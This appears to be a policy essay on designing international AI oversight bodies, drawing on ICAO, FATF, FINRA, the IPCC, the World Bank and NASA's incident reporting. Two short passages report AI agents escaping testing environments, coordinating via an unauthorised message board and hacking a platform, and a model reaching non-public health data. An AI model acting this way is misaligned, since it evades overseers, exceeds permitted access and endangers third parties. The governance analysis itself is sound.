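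Afina and Lewis explain that nuclear inspections can work because a bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI models leave no such traces. Hatz reports Baker's view that monitoring AI could be about as manageable as monitoring nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the technology in advance. Chips are physical, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little once someone has released a dangerous model's weights. The details probably matter more than the general comparison, so Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

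The line between peaceful and dangerous uses is less clear for nuclear technology than people often assume when they contrast it with AI. Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. States negotiated the line over many years, and they adopted the controls they could agree on instead of the most reliable ones. They might do the same for AI.

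The most important difference between the IAEA and an AI agency that combined promotion with monitoring is probably who would have to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only voluntarily. The IAEA's bargain therefore never had to bring the leading powers under compulsory inspection. An AI agency would have to do so, because the most dangerous models are likely to come from the countries with the most advanced AI industries. Hatz also reports Boudreaux's argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

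AI has also spread widely without an international agency to promote it. In the 1950s, governments controlled most nuclear technology, so a country that wanted it usually needed another government's help. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that billions of people already used some form of AI every day. Countries can now get many of the benefits from companies without accepting inspections, so an AI agency would have to offer them something they could not easily buy, such as cheap computing power or models in their own languages.

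## Should the body that writes safety standards also test against them?

An AI agency that left promotion to others would still have to decide whether the people who write its safety standards should also check that states or companies meet them. If one body does both jobs, the writers learn quickly which requirements do not work, but the body also judges its own standards. Aviation and anti-money laundering each have an international organisation that does both. Two detailed 2026 proposals for AI would give the jobs to different institutions.

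### How ICAO audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. For decades it mostly trusted governments to apply them. In 1992 the United States began checking whether other countries supervised their airlines properly, and restricted flights by airlines from countries that did not. ICAO then started voluntary assessments, and its members agreed to make audits compulsory from 1999.

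ICAO's auditors assess how governments supervise aviation and do not inspect airlines themselves. They ask each government several hundred standard questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the problems those inspectors find. A country's score is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer. Between 1999 and 2004, ICAO audited 181 states, nearly all its members at the time. The average score rose from a little over 60% in the early 2010s to just under 70% about ten years later, although ICAO revised the questions in between.

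ICAO's audits influenced its standards. Its audit programme had divided what a government needs to supervise aviation into eight elements, including legislation, trained staff, surveillance and a way of resolving safety problems. ICAO later wrote these elements into Annex 19, a set of safety management standards that took effect in 2013, and states then had to comply with them. A separate standard-setter could have adopted the same list, but it would have needed access to years of audit reports to know that the list was good.

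ICAO's global safety plan also set every state a target score of 75% by 2022 and 85% by 2026, so generous auditors would make the plan look more successful. But the United States and the EU still judge foreign airlines and regulators for themselves, which would probably expose ICAO if it became too lenient.

ICAO has been willing to criticize a member publicly. In 2015 its auditors found serious problems in how Thailand certified its airlines, and ICAO published a warning. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand replaced its aviation department with two bodies, one to regulate aviation and one to run airports, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The pressure came mostly from other states, which suggests that a body can write standards and audit against them without also having to punish states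 that fail.

### Can the auditor also be the helper?

ICAO also helps states fix the problems its auditors find. Since the early 1950s it has run a technical cooperation programme that supplies governments with experts, training and help in buying equipment. In 2014 it started a campaign called No Country Left Behind to direct more help to states that struggle to meet the standards.

The bureau that runs these projects earns much of its income from charging for them. This gives ICAO a reason to audit harshly at first, since a bad audit might bring the bureau a customer, and leniently afterwards, since a better audit would make the bureau's work look successful. However, the auditors work in a different bureau and do not depend on the project fees, so ICAO keeps the two jobs partly separate.

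ICAO's help probably also makes its audits easier to accept. A poor country has little reason to welcome auditors who will publish its failings without helping to fix them. Helping and auditing also share a purpose, as long as the scores measure real supervision and not paperwork. One way to look for bias would be to compare ICAO's scores with the separate American assessments for states that ICAO had helped.

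A government can get help meeting standards from an organisation other than the one that audits it. Thailand, for example, hired a subsidiary of the British aviation regulator to help it recertify its airlines. An AI body could similarly send a struggling government to another organisation, although a poor country would need someone else to pay for the help.

### How governments evaluate each other on money laundering

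The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations on how governments should fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with nine regional bodies, it covers more than 200 jurisdictions. A team of officials from other countries studies a government's laws, visits the country and drafts a report, which the members discuss and approve. The governments that write the recommendations therefore also judge each other's compliance.

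Countries that review each other might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Such leniency does not seem to protect even powerful members reliably. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gave the United States, a founding member, the lowest possible rating on its recommendation on identifying companies' real owners.

FATF's evaluations have changed both its recommendations and the way it tests compliance. Early rounds concentrated on whether countries had the right laws. Since 2013 evaluators have also rated whether the laws work. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. About half of the countries assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% identified them effectively. FATF tightened its recommendation on company ownership that year, after publishing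 poor ratings on the subject for several years. Having the same body write standards and test against them therefore does not guarantee a quick response.

ICAO and FATF show that an international body can test against its own standards for decades and still publish unwelcome results. They are weaker evidence of how well a split would have worked, because neither field has a similar organisation that only writes standards. Both also evaluate governments against standards based on long experience of plane crashes and financial crime. Under most proposals for AI, the body would test companies' models with methods only a few years old.

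### A standards body for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for AI that would do both jobs. Under *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would develop test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run tests related to national security. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Industry would probably provide most of the funding.

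Hassabis modelled this on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA creates and enforces rules, is funded by its members' fees, and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

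By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a body of this kind, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

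The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says that a working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was still discussing whether their proposed Frontier AI Standards Authority would also run tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation currently does such testing, so the Authority could write standards and leave testing to the Center.

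### The case for splitting

Nine days after Hassabis published his proposal, three policy researchers recommended a different structure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but want to separate three functions "structurally and financially" from the start. (Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, NIST.)

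The first function is writing specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Money from AI companies should not influence them. The second is building shared testing infrastructure, which the companies should pay for, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The third is evaluation, which should go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. One suggestion is to pair RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

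Shared infrastructure would make it less expensive to separate the two functions and would make different evaluators' results comparable. It is less clear who would pay the evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit several years of funding and give access to their models in the same agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either one. This suggests that some industry money would reach the evaluators, but not the people who write the specifications.

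A longer proposal followed in November. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, consider how to organise independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets specific requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 under which such organisations can apply for official designation, but it does not require any company to use one. (Kalkar and Chowdhury work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in how this market develops.)

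Their central rule is that no institution should both write the rules it works under and check that they are followed. Four principles divide the work:

- Findings are evidence and not verdicts. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what should follow from a test.
- Those who set rules do not apply them. Legislators decide which systems need verification and standard-setters decide what evaluators test against, but neither group conducts evaluations.
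- Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A separate oversight body licenses the evaluators and reviews their work, and other bodies certify their staff and settle disputes.
- Those who pay for evaluations do not control them. Companies pay into a compulsory fund, and a fund administrator chooses and pays the evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues' design separates writing standards from testing against them less strictly than the slogan suggests. Standard-setting bodies could run studies of whether a test method works, but could not test a company's product. Evaluators would propose their own methods in a plan before each evaluation. The fund administrator would be part of the oversight body but have its own governance, so the two would be only partly separate.

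| Design | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who pays for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Member states | ICAO's auditors | Mainly member states |
| FATF | Member states | Officials from other states | Mainly governments |
| Hassabis | The standards body | The same body, with US agencies and laboratories | Mostly industry |
| Companies' Standards Authority | The Authority | Undecided in September 2026 | Probably the companies |
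| Nguyen and colleagues | A body without industry money | Public-interest institutions | Not fully settled |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Legislators and standard-setters | Licensed independent evaluators | Companies, through a compulsory fund |

The greatest weakness of the design by Kalkar and colleagues may be that standard-setters would learn so little. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while standard-setters would get only anonymous, aggregated findings, such as which failures keep recurring. This protects trade secrets but withholds the attack details that drafters most need. Letting a few drafters with security clearance read the full reports would help, without requiring them to test anything.

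Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in this design do not exist yet. A government would have to create several institutions before the first evaluation could count as fully independent, and an international version would need many governments to agree on each one.

### What went wrong at FINRA's predecessor

FINRA's history appears to support separation. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also the main regulator of the dealers who traded there. In August 1996 the SEC published an investigation that found serious failings in how the NASD had regulated those dealers.

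Nasdaq's dealers made money from the gap between the price at which they bought a share and the higher price at which they sold it. They could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they used only quarters, and they sometimes harassed dealers who broke this custom. This kept the gap between the best prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125. Before May 1994, dealers used only quarters for about 78% of the domestic shares on Nasdaq's main list that cost over $10.

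The SEC found that the NASD knew of evidence for this custom by 1990 but never investigated it properly. When the NASD noticed the wide gaps, it worried mainly that companies would move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. Its commercial interest as the owner of a market seems to have distracted it from asking, as a regulator, whether dealers were cheating investors.

The dealers also had too much influence over the NASD. They dominated the committee that developed trading rules, and firms like theirs largely staffed the New York committee that reviewed membership applications. That committee encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to use an automatic system for small orders, which many dealers disliked. The scrutiny sometimes delayed applications substantially. Critics of the AI companies' plan fear that the companies would have similar influence. The Straits Times reports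 that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A standards body founded by three companies could write tests that are easy for them and expensive for a smaller rival.

The NASD's reorganisation began before the SEC's report, though people sometimes describe it as a response to that report. In 1994 the NASD appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure. The committee concluded in September 1995 that the NASD had done its regulatory work "professionally and reasonably", according to FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-84* (1995). It still recommended putting the market and the regulator into separate subsidiaries, which the NASD did in January 1996. The NASD's settlement with the SEC that August added other duties, including more public representatives in its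 governance, professional hearing officers and an independent internal audit staff.

After dividing its work between two subsidiaries, the NASD announced in 1999 that it would sell Nasdaq, and more than 80% of its members approved the sale the following January, according to the SEC Historical Society. It completed the separation only in 2006. Its chief executive wrote that the NASD was now free "from the conflicts and politics" of owning and regulating a profit-making exchange, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The next year the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

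The split also had a drawback. Nasdaq paid the NASD's regulatory subsidiary more than $138 million to regulate its market in 2002 and 2003. Investment Executive reported that a later SEC investigation found Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by a member firm but had not told the subsidiary. Before the split, the people watching the market and the people investigating the dealers had at least belonged to the same organisation, though that had not led the NASD to investigate the price custom.

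This history is weaker evidence for separating standard-setting from testing than it appears. The reform took away the NASD's stock market, but the NASD continued to write rules and check compliance, and FINRA still does both. The lesson for AI is that a regulator should not own a business its decisions affect or let the companies it regulates dominate its committees. A separate rule-writing body would have had the same problem if the same dealers had run it.

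Accounting is a better example of the split that Kalkar and colleagues want. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recalls that in 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee to write standards. In 2001 a reform made the board that writes the standards independent of its industry funders. Board members had to work full-time and cut their ties to firms, and a foundation outside their control paid them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, but the board leaves auditing to separate firms. Gadinis proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which outside auditors would verify that each company has followed a written standard.

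### Who pays the evaluator?

An auditor can be separate from the body that writes the standards and still depend on the companies it audits. In accounting, the audited company usually pays the auditor and has some say in choosing it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies did not write the law that relied on their ratings, but the banks whose securities they rated paid them and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. Nguyen et al. and Kalkar et al. both use the rating agencies as their main warning about industry funding.

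Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If someone other than the company assigns the evaluator, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time. If the company can hire three evaluators in turn and publish only the most favorable result, it passes about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Evaluators may also become more lenient if they know a strict result will lose them the client, which would raise the figure further.

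A company's payment to its evaluator matters less when the company cannot choose the evaluator. Pharmaceutical companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their drugs, but they cannot take a drug to a more lenient American regulator. The compulsory fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues works on the same principle. They also rule out paying evaluators more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and would bar evaluators from selling advice on fixing the problems they find.

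AI companies currently have much more control than this. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside the companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed. This access may produce better tests, but a company still has a lot of influence over evaluators if it can end their access or decide what they publish.

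FINRA's industry funding is also a concern. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises in securities disputes identified at least 13 candidates. This could reflect caution with a new power, but it is not encouraging. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded to Hassabis's proposal by asking for independent audits of whether companies had met the new body's standards, which would take at least some of the checking away from that body.

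FINRA's main protections are SEC supervision and a board on which public members must outnumber industry members. The AI companies' September 2026 plan had no government supervisor. If their Authority wrote the standards, ran the tests and got its money from the companies, nobody outside the industry would be able to notice that it had become too lenient.

### When governments do the testing themselves

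If neither companies nor the evaluators they pay can be fully trusted with dangerous models, a public body could test those models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined when governments take on this role in other industries by comparing nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts.

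They divided an audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. They then scored each industry on factors including how uncertain and severe its risks are, how expensive it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies judge the evidence and help develop the methods and rules and collect the evidence. Private auditors do most of the auditing of company accounts, where there are many more firms to audit and the information is less sensitive.

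For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's inner workings, or involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a market the size of the United States might need hundreds of staff.

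Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but they did not measure whether the regimes were effective. They assumed that a regime works well if it suits its industry. They studied only nine cases, which they chose from critical sectors with fast innovation, so the pattern could have other explanations, such as a major accident that led a government to take over the testing.

They observe that in several of the industries, including aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continuing access to companies' information, which let them write more standardised guidelines. Over time, this allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. The people who wrote the guidelines first gained experience close to the testing, and some separation between testing and standard-setting came later.

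Delegating the testing also has risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had missed a dangerous flaw, even though the rules for certifying aircraft were far more mature than those for testing AI models.

### Does a young science need testers and writers to work together?

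Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models reliably. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". New models soon reach top scores on old tests, evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may go out of date when the model changes. Kalkar and colleagues agree that methods are immature, and want evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question.

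The need to correct standards frequently is a good reason to keep testers and standard-writers close. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Suppose a tester discovers that a required test misses a dangerous behaviour. If the writers correct it within three months, a company might release one or two models under the flawed test. If the correction takes around three years, as developing an international standard commonly does, the company could release about 18. Hassabis suggests updating evaluations every quarter at first, which would be difficult if each change had to pass through two or three separate institutions.

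Another reason is that test questions need to stay secret. If a standard published them, companies could train their models to answer them. Hassabis therefore wants his standards body to develop tests that developers have not seen. The people who run these tests are an obvious choice to write them and keep them secret. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) similarly recommends developing standards on several tracks, with AI safety institutes in a central role to keep the tracks consistent.

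But immature testing methods also make it more dangerous for a body to judge its own work. In a mature field, outsiders can compare a test with accepted methods and notice that it is too easy. Without such methods, it is hard for them to tell an honest mistake from leniency, and the body that wrote the test may be the least likely to admit that it is bad. That body might also write standards around the tests it already knows how to run, and leave out risks that it cannot yet measure.

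These arguments probably apply to different parts of a standard. A standard sets how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and exactly what a tester should do. Testers can contribute most to the measurement method and the detailed instructions, where speed and secrecy are needed. They have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, and that decision does not need to change every quarter.

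An AI body could therefore let its testers write and revise the test methods, while member states or a separate institution set the level of acceptable risk. Outside scientists could check whether the methods work, much as Kalkar and colleagues want validation institutions to do. ICAO's arrangement is partly similar, since its member states adopt the standards, its staff conduct the audits, and American and European regulators run their own checks.

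The case for letting testers write the methods should weaken as the methods mature, because other evaluators will be able to apply a well-understood test without consulting its inventors. But organisations rarely give up a function voluntarily, and the NASD took ten years to go from separate subsidiaries to full separation from Nasdaq. A founding agreement could end the testers' role in writing methods on a set date unless member states vote to renew it.

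## What happens to fact-finding when the same body makes rules, sells advice or punishes?

An international body might find out facts about AI by testing models, summarising the science, rating how well governments oversee AI, collecting reports of incidents, or investigating who caused one. All of these jobs depend on people who could lose something if the findings are accurate, and who can often withhold information or pressure the staff. How much they could lose depends partly on the body's other jobs. A company has more reason to hide a mistake from an official who can fine it than from one who only keeps statistics.

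### Climate science and climate treaties

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to summarise research for governments. States negotiate their climate commitments elsewhere, mainly under a treaty they adopted in 1992. The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". For example, it may estimate how much the world would warm if emissions were halved by a certain year, but it does not tell anyone to halve them.

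The separation is meant to protect the science from bargaining. A higher estimate of future warming strengthens the case for deeper emissions cuts, which cost some countries far more than others. If the same officials negotiated the estimate and the cuts in one meeting, a country could accept scientific wording it disliked in return for a financial concession. A body that had already defended a target would also have less reason to look for evidence against it, much like the single investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates*.

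Governments still have a say in what the IPCC publishes. Scientists write a long report based on published research. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that representatives of 195 states must then approve the report's summary for policymakers line by line. Any change must be consistent with the scientists' report, so a government can press for vaguer wording or a deletion, but it should not be able to insert a claim that the report contradicts.

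Line-by-line approval makes the findings harder for governments to disown, since their representatives agreed to every sentence. It is also slow, with each cycle taking five to seven years, and it gives politics some influence over the text. In 2014, for instance, governments removed from one summary charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Some feared that the groupings would count against them in the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement. The charts stayed in the scientists' longer public report. Pouget and colleagues mention a more general accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

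Ho and colleagues want a "clear buffer" between experts and policymakers in their proposed Commission on Frontier AI because states' political and economic interests might influence its findings in conflicting ways. They have reason to think AI needs a stronger buffer than climate change does. They note that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, so if a government distorts the summary, many researchers can point to the literature. There is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and they warn that a commission modeled on the IPCC would not have as robust a field of research to protect it from political interests.

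They suggest giving many regions a place in the commission's main decision-making bodies and filling its working groups mostly with scientists. But they admit that broad representation may make meaningful consensus harder to reach. If so, less formal scientific panels might respond faster.

Pouget and colleagues prefer two separate reports to a single compromise. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues think one organisation could produce both, but that this would put the second report's speed, focus and independence at risk. The two teams could still share some experts and hold joint events. If the reports reached different conclusions, governments could quote whichever suited them, although the differences might also help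 readers see where the evidence is weak.

### The UN's Panel and its Dialogue

The UN gives governments less say over the text of its AI panel's reports than the IPCC gives them over its own. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve their reports line by line. The Dialogue is an annual two-day meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the Panel's reports and exchange practices. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum, so it does not draft treaties.

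The findings reach the Dialogue on a fixed timetable. The Panel presented its first report at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the next annual report will inform the second session, in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports, the Panel publishes shorter briefs, which can respond to events. One came out in September, as the General Assembly's new session opened. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it detailed how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

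The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the first report, arguing that these would politicise the Panel's job of supplying evidence. The report might have said less about safety if governments had needed to approve it. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some of the experts and officials credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

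The Panel still faces political disputes, even though governments have no say over its text. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence. Because no government approved the findings, any government can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 people.

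The Panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. Unless that changes, the Panel will spend the last part of its term without the forum meant to discuss its work. The Dialogue also received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions, which could give donors some influence over its agenda.

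The separation could weaken if the Panel also helped to set standards. Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments, regulators and the Panel together develop a global framework for evaluating frontier models, with common tests and disclosure thresholds. The Panel has useful knowledge to contribute, but one of its planned briefs is about how well governance instruments work, and a later brief on that subject might have to judge a framework the Panel had helped to write. The Panel could avoid most of this conflict by reporting which testing methods the evidence supports and leaving the thresholds to others.

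### How the World Bank lost its ranking

An assessor that also sells advice to those it assesses faces pressure to rate them favorably. From 2003, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared how countries regulated companies, and later editions ranked 190 economies. Governments cared a lot about their rank. Some paid the Bank for advice on reforming their regulations, and a better rank was an easy way to show that the advice had worked.

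The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after learning of irregular changes to the data. In December it published corrections for four economies.

| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The errors were fairly small, and one had hurt the country concerned, but the reasons for them did more damage. In September 2021 the Bank released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale and announced that it was ending *Doing Business*. The investigators found that Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank in 2017, while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. They concluded that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and senior staff in the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured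 the *Doing Business* team, which then changed some of China's data. Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund by 2021, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and said it had full confidence in her.

The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data, which helped put it at the top of the 2020 edition's list of most improved economies. Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice, and the investigators raised concerns about the conflict of interest this created. A panel of outside economists who reviewed the methodology that year recommended that the Bank stop selling governments advice on how to raise their scores.

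Combining the two jobs has some merit, since people who have compared the regulations of 190 economies know a lot about which reforms are possible. The Bank counted 294 reforms in 115 economies in the year to May 2019, but we would also expect this number if governments were learning to do well on the ranking. *Doing Business* mostly recorded what the rules required of an imaginary standard company. A government could therefore move up by changing a few procedures that real companies rarely used, and an adviser paid to improve its rank would have known which ones to change.

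Ending the paid advice would have removed only part of the problem, because the pressure over China's rank came while the Bank was asking for capital. An assessor that depends on large members for its main budget can face the same pressure even if it sells nothing. The Bank's replacement for the ranking, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It gives no single overall rank and publishes enough data for outsiders to recalculate the scores. This makes a late change to a country's data easier to notice, whoever asked for it.

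An AI body that rated how well countries oversee AI and also charged them for help with improving would have a conflict of interest. ICAO has the same conflict and limits it by keeping its auditors apart from the bureau that sells help. The AI body could also publish the same advice to everyone. If a few large members supply most of the body's money, it matters more that the people negotiating with those members cannot see or change the ratings before publication.

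### Why American pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the United States had no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

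The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so many did not trust it with reports of their mistakes. It therefore asked NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before passing on any safety information.

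The FAA has also promised that if a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and sends NASA a report within ten days, it will usually not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns about the violation another way. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

A small reward for honesty would probably not have been enough, because a regulator has to waive almost all of the penalty to make reporting worthwhile for the incidents it is least likely to discover by itself. Suppose the penalty for a mistake is F and the regulator would find out about an unreported mistake with probability q. A pilot who stays silent then faces an expected penalty of qF. If the regulator reduces the penalty by a share d for pilots who report themselves, a pilot who reports faces a penalty of (1 − d)F, which is lower only if d is greater than 1 − q. If the regulator would catch 80% of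 mistakes anyway, any reduction of more than 20% is enough. If it would catch only 5%, as might be true of near misses that nobody else noticed, the reduction has to be more than 95%.

NASA's system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives around 100,000 a year, roughly 20 times as many. It has received more than two million in total. Electronic forms made reporting easier, and airlines now forward many reports from their own programmes, so not all of the growth is due to pilots' trust in NASA. Nor does the growth mean that flying became more dangerous. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals can't be used to measure how common a particular mistake is. They do suggest that large numbers of people in a heavily regulated profession will report their own errors when doing so is safe.

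The airlines' own programmes also suggest that reports do not always have to go to a separate body. In many of these programmes, employees report to a committee made up of an FAA official and representatives of the airline and usually the union. They report despite the FAA's presence because it has agreed in advance not to punish most honest mistakes that it learns about only from a report. A regulator can receive reports directly if people believe it will keep such a promise. NASA's involvement made the promise easier to believe in the 1970s, when pilots had little experience of the FAA keeping one.

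### Reporting AI incidents

Many AI incidents resemble the near miss in Virginia in that one developer may learn of a danger that others are about to face. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, about three months later. Another developer running similar exercises that summer would have benefited from hearing about it sooner.

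Existing laws only partly separate reporting from punishment. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission can also fine them through that office. In California, developers report to the state's emergency services office, while the attorney general enforces the law. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident because reports based on different definitions are hard to compare.

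NASA's system would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made a mistake. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so a description of how a model escaped from a test might identify the company. An AI body could delay publication or combine several incidents into one account, but both would make the warning less useful. It could also take reports from individual employees, who are more like pilots, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator.

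Aviation's separate treatment of accidents and near misses would be easier to apply to AI. Developers could be required to report serious harm to the regulator, with no promise of leniency, because the public has a strong interest in holding someone responsible for it. Near misses that the regulator would probably never discover could be reported to a confidential body that cannot punish anyone. The boundary between the two would need to be clearly defined, or companies would describe every incident as a near miss.

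### An alert channel between rivals

Governments may be as reluctant as pilots to report their own failures. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

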